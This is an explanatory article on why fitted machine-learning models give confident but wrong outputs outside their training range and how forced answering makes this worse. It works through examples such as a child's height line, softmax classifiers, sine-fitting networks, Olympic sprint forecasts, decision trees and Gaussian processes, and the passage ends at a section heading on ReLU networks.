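# Why fitted models fail outside their training data, and why forcing them to answer makes it worse

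## What a fitted model is and what it means to leave its training range

A fitted model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers, which a person or a computer has set so that the function's outputs match a collection of examples. The straight line that a student draws through a few measurements on graph paper is a fitted model with two adjustable numbers. Programs that recognise faces, forecast the weather and write text are also fitted models, and the largest have many billions of adjustable numbers. Machine learning is the field that builds such functions by computer, and setting the numbers is called training.

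Fitted models often work very well on inputs that resemble their training examples. When an input resembles none of those examples, the model still returns an output, which can be badly wrong while looking just like a good one. How much harm this causes depends partly on the examples, the kind of function, and whether the people who built and installed the model gave it a way to return no answer.

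### A line through four points

Suppose a parent measures a child at ages 4, 6, 8 and 10 and records heights of 102, 115, 128 and 139 centimetres. Age is the input, height is the output, and the four pairs are the training data. The parent describes them with a straight line, height = a + b × age. The numbers a and b are the parameters, the part of the function that fitting adjusts.

To choose between pairs of values for a and b, the parent needs a loss, which is a rule that turns the gap between a predicted height and a measured one into a penalty. The most common rule squares the gap. The average squared gap over the four measurements is smallest when a = 77.6 and b = 6.2. That line misses the four heights by 0.4, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.6 centimetres, so its average squared gap is 0.30.

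Larger models follow the same recipe. Duarte, Seljak and Terao (2025), in *Machine Learning*, a review for particle physicists, write the quantity to minimise as

training loss = (1/n) × [L(y₁, f(x₁)) + … + L(yₙ, f(xₙ))]

where f is the model, L the loss, and the x's and y's are the inputs and correct outputs of the n training examples. For a straight line, school algebra gives the best parameters directly. A neural network is a function that passes its input through many layers of multiplication and addition, with a simple nonlinear step between layers, and for such a function no comparable formula exists. The computer instead uses gradient descent. It works out how steeply the training loss rises with each parameter, moves every parameter a small step in the downhill direction, and repeats.

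The parent chose a straight line before computing any loss. All the lines that a and b can produce make up the hypothesis class, the set of functions a given kind of model can represent. Training only picks a function from that set. If the class is too small, none of its functions can fit the data (underfitting). A very large class can fit accidents of the particular examples and then do badly on new ones (overfitting). To catch overfitting, practitioners keep some examples out of training and use them as test data. If the parent also measured 108 centimetres at age 5 and 134 at age 9, the line's predictions of 108.6 and 133.4 give an average squared miss of 0.36, which is too close to the training loss to suggest overfitting, though a little worse.

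### From raw scores to labels

Predicting a height is regression because the output is a number. In classification, the output is one label from a finite list chosen before training. Duarte and colleagues give the example of a particle detector whose readings come from either electrons or protons.

Practitioners usually have a classifier output a probability for each label, and they define the loss as minus the logarithm of the probability on the correct label. A probability of 0.9 on the correct label gives a loss of 0.105, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.6. They don't use the number of mistakes as the loss because it changes in jumps, which leaves gradient descent no slope to follow.

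The probabilities typically come from a formula called softmax. The network first computes a raw score z for every label, which may be any number, positive or negative. Softmax then converts the K scores as follows:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / [exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K)]

Softmax takes the exponential of each score, which makes every term positive, and divides by the total, which makes the results add up to 1. Suppose a classifier with only the labels "dog" and "cat" gives a picture a score of 2 for dog and 0 for cat. Since exp(2) is 7.39 and exp(0) is 1, the probability of dog is 7.39/8.39, or 0.88, and the probability of cat is 0.12. A picture that scores −8 for dog and −10 for cat gets the same probabilities, because they depend only on the difference between the scores. If the overall level of the scores held any hint that the picture fitted neither label, the probabilities do not include it.

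Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025), in *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, imagine showing a fox to a dog-and-cat classifier of this kind. The two probabilities must still sum to 1, so the classifier divides them between dog and cat. *SmoothOperator* (2026), a paper on recognising images from unlisted classes, explicitly includes this condition by writing the output as p(y | x, y ∈ C), the probability of label y for image x given that the true label is on the list C. An output of "dog, 88%" therefore gives the probability that the animal is a dog, assuming it is either a dog or a cat.

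A model's confidence is the probability it assigns to its own answer. A fox sometimes produces low confidence, near 50% for each label, as one would hope, but *Known Meets Unknown* (2025) cites earlier studies in which softmax probabilities were unreliable for spotting unknown classes.

### Inside and outside the training range

The training range is the region of inputs that the training examples cover. For the child, it runs from age 4 to age 10. A model interpolates when it produces an output for an input inside this range and extrapolates when the input is outside it. If there is only one input variable, two numbers mark the ends of the range. With many variables, the range is usually defined as the convex hull, the smallest region without dents that contains every training point.

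At age 7 the line gives 121 centimetres, which is a sensible interpolation. At age 30 it gives 263.6 centimetres, much taller than any living person. Changing a and b would not fix this, because growth stops and a straight line cannot climb 6 centimetres a year and then level off. The test data did not reveal the problem because both test ages lay between 4 and 10. Other fitted models have the same limitation. *PAC Learning is just Bipartite Matching (Sort of)* (2025) sets out the usual assumption in the theory of learning from examples, which is that test examples come from the same source as the training data. A low test error is therefore evidence only about that source.

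Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs a model receives in use and those in its training data. It concerns the whole population of inputs, whereas extrapolation concerns one input at a time, and either can occur without the other. A rare case from an unchanged source may fall outside the training range. Duarte and colleagues describe a shift in which every input may look familiar. Physicists often train a classifier on equal numbers of signal and background events, although signal may be very scarce in the real data. Suppose the classifier gives an event a 90% probability of being signal. Because the training numbers were equal, this means the event's readings are nine times as likely under signal as under background. If only one real event in a hundred is signal, Bayes' theorem gives 9 × 0.01 / (9 × 0.01 + 0.99), or about 8%. The classifier's 90% is correct for the proportions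 it was trained on but almost eleven times too high for the real data.

Tamang and colleagues sort shifts by what has changed. In covariate shift, the inputs look different but the correct label for any given input stays the same. For example, a model trained on photographs of dogs on grass might be shown a dog in a raincoat against a dark background. The correct label is still available, and a better model would choose it. In semantic shift, the relation between inputs and labels changes, as when the model is shown a fox but has no label for foxes. Every available label is then wrong, so the only good outcome is a refusal.

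An ordinary fitted model processes both cases the same way it processes routine inputs. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025), a textbook, defines a hypothesis as a function from the sample space to the label space, and a function has a value at every point in its domain. The line returns 65.2 centimetres for an age of minus two. An image classifier accepts any grid of pixel values of the right size, whether it shows a dog, a chest X-ray or television static. For each image, the computer multiplies by the same weights, adds in the same order and applies the same softmax. No step measures how far the input is from the nearest training example, and most neural networks do not store those examples after training.

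Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) write in *Exactness at Inference* that a neural network outside its training data "does not fail to answer", because it performs the same operation there as on familiar input. The output therefore arrives in the same format and at the same speed. A person who knows about human height will catch the error in the 263.6 centimetres prediction, but the fitted line does not contain that knowledge. Some kinds of model return an uncertainty estimate with each prediction, and engineers can add a separate check that compares new inputs with the training data. But someone has to build these in, and they can also be wrong.

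### Where the obligation to answer comes from

*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) observes that the key function of these models, always returning a prediction for a new input, is also a drawback. A model can instead abstain, meaning that it declines to answer, for example by returning "I don't know" or passing the case to a person. The paper gives two reasons to abstain. The first is ambiguity, where the model cannot recover the right answer even though it has plenty of data, perhaps because two classes overlap there. The second is novelty, where the input is too unlike the training data.

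Forced answering is any arrangement that makes abstention impossible, forbids it, or scores it as badly as an error. It can come from the model's list of possible outputs, the scoring, or the system around the model, and fixing one of these does not change the others.

A softmax classifier for dogs and cats has no output that means "none of these". Translation software can have the same gap in a less obvious form, with no way to question a meaningless input as a human translator would. In 2018 the technology site Motherboard reported that when someone typed "dog" 19 times and asked for a translation from Maori into English, Google Translate produced a fluent passage about the end times and the return of Jesus. Alexander Rush, a Harvard computer scientist, explained that such a model learns from examples that nearly all look like human language, and that training makes it produce something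 that also looks like human language "at all costs". On his account, when an input is very unlike the examples, the model produces a fluent sentence unrelated to that input.

The direct fix is to give the model an extra output besides its ordinary answers, which Hendrickx and colleagues write as ∅. *Open-Set Plankton Recognition* (2025), a paper on identifying plankton in images, describes a method called OpenMax that computes a score for an unknown class and compares it with the scores for the known ones. A model may still not choose the extra output when it should, and the consequences can be serious. In *Validation of artificial intelligence prediction models for skin cancer diagnosis*, Combalia (2022) reported that the top 25 algorithms in a 2019 contest classified 47.1% of images from untrained categories as malignant, even though the contest allowed the answer "unknown".

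Scoring can compel an answer even when a blank is allowed. The SAT, an American university entrance test, used to deduct a quarter of a point for each wrong answer. The Los Angeles Times (2014) reported the decision to drop this rule in *SAT overhaul to make essay optional, end penalty for wrong answers*. With five choices per question, a blind guess under the old rule was worth 1/5 − (4/5 × 1/4) = 0 points on average, the same as a blank. The version introduced in March 2016 had four choices and no deduction, so a blind guess was worth a quarter of a point more than a blank on average, and the University of Delaware's *Meet the new SAT* told candidates never to leave a question blank. Developers of language models, the programs behind chatbots, have the same incentive to favour guessing. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) found in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes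 hallucinations* that the vast majority of popular tests for these models mark each answer either right or wrong, and typically count an admission of ignorance as wrong.

The remaining source is a system, separate from the model and its marks, that acts on whatever the model outputs. A bus-lane camera in Bath, England, photographed a pedestrian whose top bore the word "knitter", with a handbag covering one of the letters. According to the BBC's *Bus lane camera mistakes woman's sweater for number plate*, the camera system read the word as KN19 TER, the number plate of Dave Knight, who lives in Surrey and had not been in the city. Knight was sent a fine. Autoblog (2021) noted that the process from photograph to posted fine appeared to be entirely automated, with nobody looking at the picture. A plate reader able to report "unreadable" would have helped only if the council had arranged for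 someone to receive such reports. When Knight's wife, Paula, contacted the council, staff at first told her that the fine would need paying, but the council cancelled it after one of them looked at the photograph.

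## Why training data do not settle the answer outside their range

The line fitted to the child's heights gives 263.6 centimetres at age 30, but other curves fit the same four measurements equally well and can give any other number there. One such curve is the line plus the term c × (x − 4)(x − 6)(x − 8)(x − 10), where x is the age and c is any number. The term is zero at each measured age, so the new curve has the same errors as the line at those ages. With c = 0.001, the curve stays within 0.016 centimetres of the line everywhere between ages 4 and 10, too close for the extra test measurements at ages 5 and 9 to distinguish the two. At age 30 the four brackets multiply to 274,560, so the curve gives 538 centimetres with c = 0.001 and −11 centimetres with c = −0.001.

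A different term, r × max(0, x − 10), makes the agreement exact because it is zero up to age 10. After that, it changes by r centimetres a year. If r is 0, the original line continues, and if r is −6.2, growth stops at age 10 and the child stays 139.6 centimetres tall. Every value of r gives the same heights throughout the training range, but beyond it the difference between the heights given by any two values grows without limit as age increases. Dakhmouche and Gorji (2025), in *Why Can't Neural Networks Master Extrapolation?*, call extrapolation ill-posed because the true function could behave in infinitely many ways outside the range.

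Nobody would seriously propose most of these curves, but keeping only smooth functions with short formulas still leaves more than one candidate.

### A sine wave and a polynomial that imitates it

The sine function, sin(x), swings between −1 and 1 and repeats every 2π, or about 6.28. Its ninth-degree Taylor polynomial consists of the first five terms of an infinite series for the sine:

p(x) = x − x³/6 + x⁵/120 − x⁷/5040 + x⁹/362880

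| x | sin(x) | p(x) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.9093 | 0.9093 |
| π | 0 | 0.0069 |
| 2π | 0 | 11.9 |
| 10 | −0.54 | 1448 |

Between −π and π, the two functions never differ by more than about 0.007. Both are smooth and have short formulas, so a preference for simple functions does not rule out either one.

Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, trained networks on this pair. They fitted a network with five hidden layers of 256 units to 128 noise-free points of the sine between −π and π, repeating the training from three random starts. They measured its error between π and 3π as the average miss divided by the average size of the true value. By this measure, a model that always returned zero would have an error of 100%. The network's error was 0.3% inside the training range and 155.9% outside it.

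Next they trained the same kind of network on points from the polynomial. Outside the training range, its outputs were 154.3% off the sine and 100.5% off the polynomial, compared with 155.9% and 100.6% for the sine-trained network. The continuation followed neither function, and it seems to have hardly depended on which one had produced the data.

Changing the inputs solved the problem for the sine. An otherwise identical network that received sin x and cos x instead of x had an error of 0.3% both inside and outside the training range. The new inputs in effect supplied the period of the wave. Because x = 1 and x = 1 + 2π produce the same pair of inputs, the interval from π to 3π contained nothing new to the network. This choice of inputs also assumed that the sine was the correct function, and the network's error measured against the polynomial was 99.8%.

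### Testing inside the range

Noise-free data do separate the sine from the polynomial in principle, because the two differ slightly. Real measurements contain noise, and Aguilar and colleagues derived a limit on what any test could then achieve. Suppose that n measurements inside the range have random errors with standard deviation σ, and that two candidate functions differ there by a root-mean-square gap ε. Whatever procedure someone uses to pick between the candidates, for at least one of them its chance of picking correctly is no more than

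Φ(√n × ε / 2σ)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. For the sine and the polynomial, ε is 0.0016. With 128 measurements and σ = 0.1 the limit is 54%, hardly better than a coin toss.

More data would raise the limit, to 95% with about 42,000 measurements at the same noise level. But ruling out one alternative function still leaves others that are closer to the sine on the training range. Adding the next term of the series produces an eleventh-degree polynomial that stays within 0.0005 of the sine on that range but equals −1057 at x = 10. For functions that agree exactly inside the range, such as the height curves with different values of r, ε is zero and the limit stays at 50% regardless of the number of measurements.

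Held-out test data come from the same range as the training data, so they can't settle the answer outside it either. Models that score alike on such a test can still differ widely outside that range.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, built 1,000 models that predict eye pressure from genetic data. Each model used a different selection from groups of nearly interchangeable genetic markers. The models scored similarly on held-out British participants in UK Biobank, a health database. Their scores varied far more on non-British participants, and the rank correlation between the two sets of scores was only 0.135, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation.

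Cross-validation, a common way to choose between kinds of model, holds out each part of the training data in turn and scores every candidate on the held-out part. Aguilar and colleagues applied it to 200 slightly noisy points from a sine curve between −π and 0. The candidates were a fit on sin x and cos x, a seventh-degree polynomial, a ninth-degree polynomial and a straight line. Cross-validation chose the sine-and-cosine fit in 244 of 300 trials and a polynomial in the other 56.

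When the researchers instead scored the candidates on 100 points between 0 and π, just outside the training window, they selected the right one all 300 times. When the outside points came from a strip only 0.04 wide, accuracy was 72%, below the 81% from cross-validation. The method works because it widens the range the data cover, but the data still do not settle which candidate is right beyond that wider range.

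Overfitting is a different problem from failure outside the training range. Held-out data from the same source reveal it, and a larger sample reduces it. In the sine experiment, the training data had no noise and the networks fitted them closely, so overfitting does not explain the errors outside the training range.

More data inside the range improves the fit there. Rocha and colleagues fitted x² between −3 and 3 with small networks whose output is made of straight pieces. Increasing the training points from 5 to 150 cut the error from 0.399 to 0.052, mostly because the bends between pieces moved to better places. Past the last data point, the output of such a network still follows a straight line while x² curves upward.

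### When extrapolation succeeds

Rocha and colleagues require both representability, meaning that the true rule lies in the hypothesis class, and observability, meaning that the training data distinguish that rule from the others in the class.

Whether a ReLU network can learn the absolute value |x| from data depends on where the training inputs lie. The function |x| is x for positive numbers and −x for negative ones, so its graph bends at zero. A ReLU network is built from units that return zero for a negative input and the input itself otherwise, and two such units can represent |x| exactly, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Trained on an interval around zero, the network recovers |x| and extrapolates with essentially no error. If the training inputs all lay between 1 and 5, where |x| equals x, the data would contain no evidence of a bend at zero.

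A ReLU network can represent a sawtooth with fifty teeth exactly, because each tooth consists of straight pieces. But if the training data cover three teeth, the network does not produce the other forty-seven. It fails only because their corners never appeared in the data.

Observability in this sense depends on the true rule having no bends outside the training range, which the data cannot confirm. A ReLU network can represent a function that equals |x| up to x = 20 and is flat afterwards, and this function fits training data between −5 and 5 as well as |x| does. The network gets |x| right outside that range because training tends not to add bends where there are no data, and the true rule has none there.

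Even a class that contains the right formula may leave the forecast open, as D'Amour and colleagues showed with a simulated epidemic. In the standard model, the number of infected people I changes at the rate

dI/dt = β × I × S/N − I/D

where S is the number of people still susceptible, N the population, β the transmission rate and D the number of days a person stays infectious. Early on, nearly everyone is susceptible, so S/N is close to 1 and infections grow at the rate β − 1/D. The early data determine only that difference. It equals 0.2 per day when β = 0.3 and D = 10, and also when β = 1.2 and D = 1. In the first case about 30% of the population is infected at the peak, and in the second about 1.5%.

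In the simulation, fits that were identical on the early data predicted peaks that differed by orders of magnitude. The starting value of D in the fitting program determined the forecast. Epidemiologists narrow the choice with outside information, such as patient studies for D and contact patterns for β.

Training data can also leave the effect of combining inputs undetermined. Suppose researchers test two drugs at many doses, but always one drug at a time. An interaction proportional to the product of the two doses would be zero in every test, so the results are compatible with any such interaction, however large. *Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions* (2026) works out what data of this kind can identify if one assumes a particular form for the response and for how noise enters it.

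A strong enough assumption can completely determine a function outside the training range. *ANGLE* (2026), a paper on predicting angles, restricts its models to analytic functions, which a power series describes around every point. If two analytic functions agree on an interval, they agree everywhere on the connected domain they share. But this theorem requires exact agreement over the interval, which a finite set of noisy measurements cannot establish. The sine and its polynomial, for example, are both analytic and come within 0.007 of each other without agreeing.

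### Whether only exact recovery generalises

Rocha and colleagues go further than the two conditions and hold that a model generalises outside its training data only when its computation is structurally equivalent to the process that generated the data. This means that its parts and operations mirror those of the process for every admissible input, so a close approximation does not qualify. They offer this as a criterion for predicting successes and failures and acknowledge that it is not a theorem.

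In one experiment, researchers tried to recover the function sin(x² + y²) from training points at distances of 1 to 2.2 from the origin. A program that searched through formulas found the exact expression. Networks built from sine units fitted the training data with a loss below 0.00005, but had errors of 1.10 to 1.31 at distances between 2.2 and 4, even though the function's values always lie between −1 and 1. When the researchers removed sine from the search program's list of operations, it also failed, returning a wrong formula.

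A theorem from the same month counts against the criterion. Adcock, Brugiapaglia and Wang (2026), in *Into the danger zone*, consider holomorphic functions, which are smooth enough to extend to complex-valued inputs. Each training input runs from −1 to 1, which gives a box, and the test inputs may lie anywhere in a certain larger box, even wholly outside the first. Apart from a contribution from noise, the largest error in the bigger box shrinks with the number m of training points at least as fast as

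(m / log⁴ m)^(1 − 1/p)

Here p lies between 0 and 1, and smaller values give faster rates but require smoother functions. At p = 1/2, doubling the data roughly halves this bound if one ignores the logarithm. The result holds for polynomials and for a family of neural networks, both of which only approximate the target. Under this assumption, more data inside the range improve answers outside it.

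The theorem requires more smoothness as the box grows. At p = 1/2, doubling the width of the box in every direction requires about seven times as much smoothness, on the theorem's scale, as widening it by a quarter. The result also works best with many inputs, most of which affect the output very smoothly. Adcock and colleagues note that with only a few inputs, the fastest-converging methods magnify errors in the data exponentially outside the range.

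Aguilar and colleagues found that inexact input features can still reduce error outside the training range. They tested models of a periodic function of two inputs one full period outside that range. The error was 0.008 with sine and cosine features of the correct frequency, 0.05 when the frequency was 2% too low, 0.26 when it was 10% too low, and 0.55 without such features. Inside the range, the features that were 10% off fit slightly better than the correct ones. On a target with four interacting inputs, however, correct features for only some of the inputs gave errors of 0.50 to 0.60, compared with 0.35 for no such features.

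The criterion is therefore too strong as a statement about useful accuracy, because an approximation can extrapolate over a limited distance. That distance depends on how smooth the true rule is and how nearly right the assumptions are. Further out, small errors accumulate. For example, a frequency that is 2% wrong puts a wave half a cycle out of step after 25 periods. The criterion is much more plausible at unlimited distance, except where the true rule levels off.

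### Knowledge that the data do not contain

Physical laws are the best-tested source of the missing information. Kepler's third law relates a planet's orbital period T to the size of its orbit a and the mass of its star M. In logarithms it is a straight-line rule:

log T = 1.5 log a − 0.5 log M + constant

Aguilar and colleagues fitted such a rule to 1,881 planets that orbit within half the Earth–Sun distance of their stars, then tested it on 481 planets at up to forty times that limit. The fitted coefficients were 1.493 and −0.493, and the error in the outer planets' predicted periods was 3.8%. A neural network given a and M directly had an error of 6.9% inside the training range and 79.0% outside it. Giving the network the logarithms reduced the outside error only to 60.9%, because a network of that kind does not continue a straight line beyond its training data. The input features and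 the hypothesis class therefore have to suit each other.

Building a symmetry into a model also helps, but only for changes in the input that the symmetry covers. Rocha and colleagues trained models on a quantity that falls with the square of the distance from a centre and is the same at every angle. Models that used only the distance had an error of 0.046 at unseen angles, about the same as at familiar angles. At unseen distances, their error was 4.88, twice that of ordinary networks.

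Prior knowledge can also come from earlier training. In the experiment by Aguilar and colleagues, TimesFM, a forecasting model pretrained on a large collection of time series, continued the sine data with an error of 8.9%, although its input did not specify that the data were periodic. When given the polynomial's data, it again produced something close to a sine, with an error of 99.8%. A network's design can have a similar effect. Dakhmouche and Gorji combined sub-networks of different depths and cut the average squared error outside the training range from 1.172 to 0.082 on a sine. On a curve that levels off, the same change raised the error from 0.0018 to 0.0076.

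Features can be useful without describing the process that generated the data. Aguilar and colleagues trained a network to find tumours in tissue images from three hospitals and tested it on a hospital that stains its samples differently. The chance that it ranked a random tumour image above a random normal one was 0.998 on the familiar hospitals and 0.754 on the new one. Correcting the colours with a physical model of how dyes absorb light raised the new hospital's score to 0.984, but rescaling each image's colour channels, with no model of staining, raised it to 0.987. The physical correction moved the new images back into the training range, raising the share inside the colour region that holds 95% of the training images from 29% to 95%.

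## What fitted curves, trees and small networks do past the last data point

The training data don't determine what happens outside their range, so a model's predictions there depend mostly on its form. To show this, the table compares four kinds of model fitted to the child's four heights, giving their predictions for an age inside the training range and for age 30.

| Model | Height at 7½ (cm) | Height at 30 (cm) |
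|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 124.1 | 263.6 |
| Cubic polynomial | 124.9 | −301 |
| Decision tree | 128 | 139 |
| Gaussian process | 124.9 | 121 |

The predictions differ by at most 4 centimetres inside the range of the training data, but by more than 5 metres at age 30. None of the predictions for age 30 is a likely adult height.

### Polynomials magnify small errors

A polynomial adds up powers of its input, each multiplied by an adjustable number. A cubic goes up to x³ and can pass exactly through any four points, while a quartic goes up to x⁴ and can pass through any five. Far from the data, the highest power outgrows the others, so the curve shoots up or down.

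The direction of the child's curve depends on a slight slowing of growth. The height rose by 13, 13 and 11 centimetres over the three two-year gaps, and the cubic through the four points continues that slowing at an ever faster rate until the height is negative. If the parent had read the last height as 140 centimetres instead of 139, the cubic would have given −15 centimetres at age 30, and a reading of 141 would have given 271. Each centimetre at age 10 moves the prediction at age 30 by 286 centimetres, but the prediction at age 7 by less than a millimetre.

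The arithmetic is easiest to follow with evenly spaced points. Suppose a quartic passes through measurements at x = 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. Its prediction anywhere else is a weighted sum of the five measured values, with weights that depend only on where the prediction is made:

| Measurement at | Weight when predicting at x = 2.5 | Weight when predicting at x = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 5 |
| 1 | −0.16 | −24 |
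| 2 | 0.70 | 45 |
| 3 | 0.47 | −40 |
| 4 | −0.04 | 15 |

Each column adds up to 1, apart from rounding. An error of 0.1 in the middle measurement moves the prediction at x = 2.5 by 0.07 and the prediction at x = 6 by 4.5. The middle weight is x(x − 1)(x − 3)(x − 4)/4, which is 945 at x = 10, so the same error moves the prediction there by 94.5. If all five measurements have independent random errors with a standard deviation of 0.1, the prediction at x = 6 has a standard deviation of 6.7.

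A least-squares straight line fitted to the same five points is far less sensitive to random errors. Its weights at x = 6 run from −0.6 to 1, and the same errors give its prediction a standard deviation of only 0.13. If the true relation is curved, the line will also be wrong by an amount that this standard deviation doesn't include.

High-degree polynomials can also go wrong inside the training range, for a different reason. In 1901 Carl Runge studied polynomials that pass exactly through evenly spaced points on a smooth, bell-shaped curve, 1/(1 + 25x²), between −1 and 1. As he added points and raised the degree, the polynomials swung further from the curve near the two ends. These swings occur between data points, even when the data contain no errors. Placing the points more densely towards the ends prevents them. For Runge's curve, however, this works only out to about x = 1.02, and beyond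 that the polynomials still get worse as the degree rises.

Polynomials extrapolate very well when the true rule is a polynomial. Gonzalez and Lara (2025), in *Interpretable neural network system identification method for two families of second-order systems*, tried to recover the forces in simulated oscillators from their recorded motion. One was the van der Pol oscillator, which follows the equation

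x″ + μ(x² − 1)x′ + kx = F(t)

where x is the position, x′ the velocity, x″ the acceleration and F an outside force. Its friction and spring terms are both polynomials in x, and polynomial fitting recovered them almost to the precision of the computer's arithmetic. The second system was a stick–slip oscillator, in which friction jumps abruptly as the motion changes direction. No polynomial has a jump, and only the version built from neural networks reproduced the motion.

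Errors can also compound in a simulation, because each computed position becomes the input for the next step. A small error can push the model outside its training range, where its errors are larger and push it further out. Gonzalez and Lara fitted the stick–slip system with a standard equation-finding method that had no constraints on which terms it could combine. Spurious terms made the simulation diverge, with errors above a million.

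### Straight lines and the 2156 Olympics

Statisticians usually attach a prediction interval to a fitted line, meaning a range that should contain a new measurement with a stated probability. For a 95% interval the formula is

prediction ± t × s × √(1 + 1/n + (x − x̄)² / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²)

n is the number of measurements, x̄ is their average input, s measures their scatter around the line, and t is a multiplier that is larger for small samples. Under the root, the 1 accounts for the scatter of a single new measurement and 1/n for uncertainty about the line's height. The last term accounts for uncertainty about the line's slope, and it is the only one that grows with distance from the data.

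For the child, n is 4, x̄ is 7 years, s is 0.77 centimetres and t is 4.30. The interval is 121 ± 3.7 centimetres at age 7 and 263.6 ± 17.5 centimetres at age 30. The second interval is almost five times as wide, but even its lower end, 246 centimetres, would make the child one of the tallest people ever recorded. The formula includes only the uncertainty about which straight line is right, assuming one of them is, and has no term for the possibility that growth stops.

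A forecast about Olympic sprinters became a standard example of this problem. In a 2004 letter to *Nature*, *Momentous sprint at the 2156 Olympics?*, Tatem, Guerra and colleagues fitted one straight line to a century of men's winning times in the 100 metres and another to the women's. The lines explained 79% and 88% of the variation in the times, and more complicated curves did not fit significantly better. The women's line fell faster and met the men's at the 2156 Games, where the forecast winning times were 8.079 seconds for women and 8.098 for men.

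Rice (2004), in *Sprint research runs into a credibility gap*, replied that the same analysis predicts times below zero in about 2636. Its forecasts for 2008 and 2156 imply that the women's time falls by 0.0168 seconds a year. At that rate, the 8.079 seconds forecast for 2156 would reach zero about 480 years later, which matches Rice's date. The lines also fail when extended backwards. *The gender gap in 100-meter dash times*, a case study from the Calling Bullshit website on misleading statistics, extended them to the first ancient Games in 776 BC and got a winning time of about 40 seconds, a brisk walking pace.

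The letter did report its uncertainty, giving a 95% range of 2064 to 2788 for the year of the crossing. But the men's line gives a winning time of about 1.1 seconds in 2788. Widening the range added more impossible races because every line in the calculation keeps falling for ever.

The lines did well in the short term. For 2008 they predicted 9.73 ± 0.144 seconds for men and 10.57 ± 0.232 for women, and Usain Bolt won in 9.69 and Shelly-Ann Fraser in 10.78. Calling Bullshit found that the winning times at all three Games after the letter fell inside its intervals. But the women's times were well above their line, and refitting with the new results moved the predicted crossing more than eighty years later.

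*Universality, Limits and Predictability of Gold-Medal Performances at the Olympic Games* reports the opposite forecast, from fits in which winning times approach a limit for each sex. Women never overtake men in these fits, and the gap settles at about 14%. That figure is also uncertain, because the women's record covered 19 Games and did not determine their limit precisely. Whether a model predicts a crossing depends on whether it uses a line or a levelling curve, and a few dozen winning times are not enough to show which is right.

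Rohrer (2024), in *Researcher bias and the enduring gap*, criticises the 2004 letter for using a single race every four years when world records draw on many competitions. In those records, the gap between men and women essentially stopped narrowing in the 1980s. A 1992 letter to Nature had already extended straight lines through marathon records and predicted that women would overtake men in 1998. Rohrer treats the 2004 forecast as a serious error of the same kind, while *Calling Bullshit* suggests it was a joke about the dangers of extrapolation.

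### Trees keep their last value

A decision tree puts an input through a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether the age is above 9, until the input reaches an endpoint called a leaf. The tree then returns the average of the training outputs in that leaf. A tree with one leaf for each of the child's measurements returns 139 centimetres for every age above 9. Inputs beyond either end of the data always land in the outermost leaves, so the output stays flat there.

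Combining trees does not change this. A random forest averages many trees, and gradient boosting adds up trees that each correct the errors of the earlier ones. A sum or average of flat continuations is also flat. *Explainable AI for Solar PV Power Forecasting* (2026) describes these combinations as the standard models for solar forecasting from tables of data, and names their inability to extrapolate as their main weakness. For example, if the owner of a solar plant adds panels, a random forest trained on data from the smaller plant cannot forecast more power than that plant ever produced.

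A flat continuation can be badly wrong, even though it rules out negative heights and three-metre adults. *Adaptive Alarm Threshold Prediction in 4G Mobile Networks* (2026) describes models that set alarm levels for a mobile phone network. The test data included the day the network was under the most stress, when one input reached 15.3, compared with a training maximum of 7.5. XGBoost, a widely used boosting program, had been the strongest model for some targets, but its R² on two others was −12.46 and −113.44. R² is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a model that always predicts the average of the test outputs, so a score of −113.44 means XGBoost's squared error was about 114 times that of the constant prediction.

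The paper recommends neural networks where extreme days are likely because they interpolate smoothly between learned patterns. That reason does not apply to an input at twice the training maximum, because the network has learned no patterns beyond that maximum to interpolate towards. A network may have done better on this day, but its predictions past the data also come from its functional form.

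Flat responses also occur for reasons other than extrapolation. *Modeling Shipping Emissions* (Kasahara, Peters and Xu, 2026) compared ways of predicting ships' fuel use. In the standard engineering calculation, engine power rises with the cube of speed. A ship that sails 10% slower therefore needs about 27% less power, and since the voyage takes longer, it burns about 19% less fuel. The machine-learning models predicted total fuel use to within a few percent, but their predictions hardly changed when the researchers lowered the speeds in the data.

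The flat response reversed the policy conclusion of an illustrative cost–benefit calculation for bulk carriers. Slowing down was worthwhile under models with the engineering response, because the fuel and carbon savings exceeded the cost of longer voyages, but not under models with the flat response. Kasahara and colleagues found that extrapolation accounted for only a modest part of the flatness in the tree-based models and that measurement error did not explain the rest, so a model can get the effect of an input wrong even where it has data.

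### Gaussian processes return to a chosen average

A Gaussian process starts from a probability distribution over functions and narrows it down using the data. The user chooses a prior mean, which is the output to expect before seeing any data, and a kernel, which sets how closely the outputs at two inputs are related. A common kernel is

k(x, x′) = σ² × exp(−(x − x′)² / 2ℓ²)

where σ is the prior standard deviation and ℓ is the distance over which outputs remain similar. For the child's heights, the figures in the table come from a prior mean of 121 centimetres (the average of the four measurements), σ = 20 centimetres and ℓ = 3 years.

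At age 7 this model predicts a height of 121.7 centimetres, with a 95% range of about ±0.9 centimetres. Past age 10 the influence of the measurements fades. The predicted height peaks at about 142 centimetres around age 12, then falls to 126 at age 16 and 121 at age 20. At age 30, the height's correlation with the nearest measurement is only about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰, so the model returns its prior mean.

Unlike the tree, the Gaussian process also shows how uncertain its prediction is. Its 95% range at age 30 is 121 ± 39 centimetres, more than forty times as wide as at age 7. If software reports only the 121, the user can't see that this prediction is much less certain than the one for age 7.

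The warning is still inadequate at age 30, where the range runs from 82 to 160 centimetres and excludes an ordinary adult height of 175. Far from the data, the range's width depends only on σ, which the user chose, and a value suited to children is too small for adults. The return to the mean also depends on the kernel. A kernel that includes a linear trend or a repeating cycle will continue that pattern instead, even though the pattern may not hold beyond the data.

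*Uncertainty-Aware Extrapolation in Bayesian Oblique Trees* (2026) places a Gaussian process in each leaf of a tree. Near a leaf's training points, the output is mostly the tree's prediction. As the input moves away from them, the output shifts smoothly to the Gaussian process's prediction and the stated uncertainty grows.

### Why ReLU networks continue in straight lines

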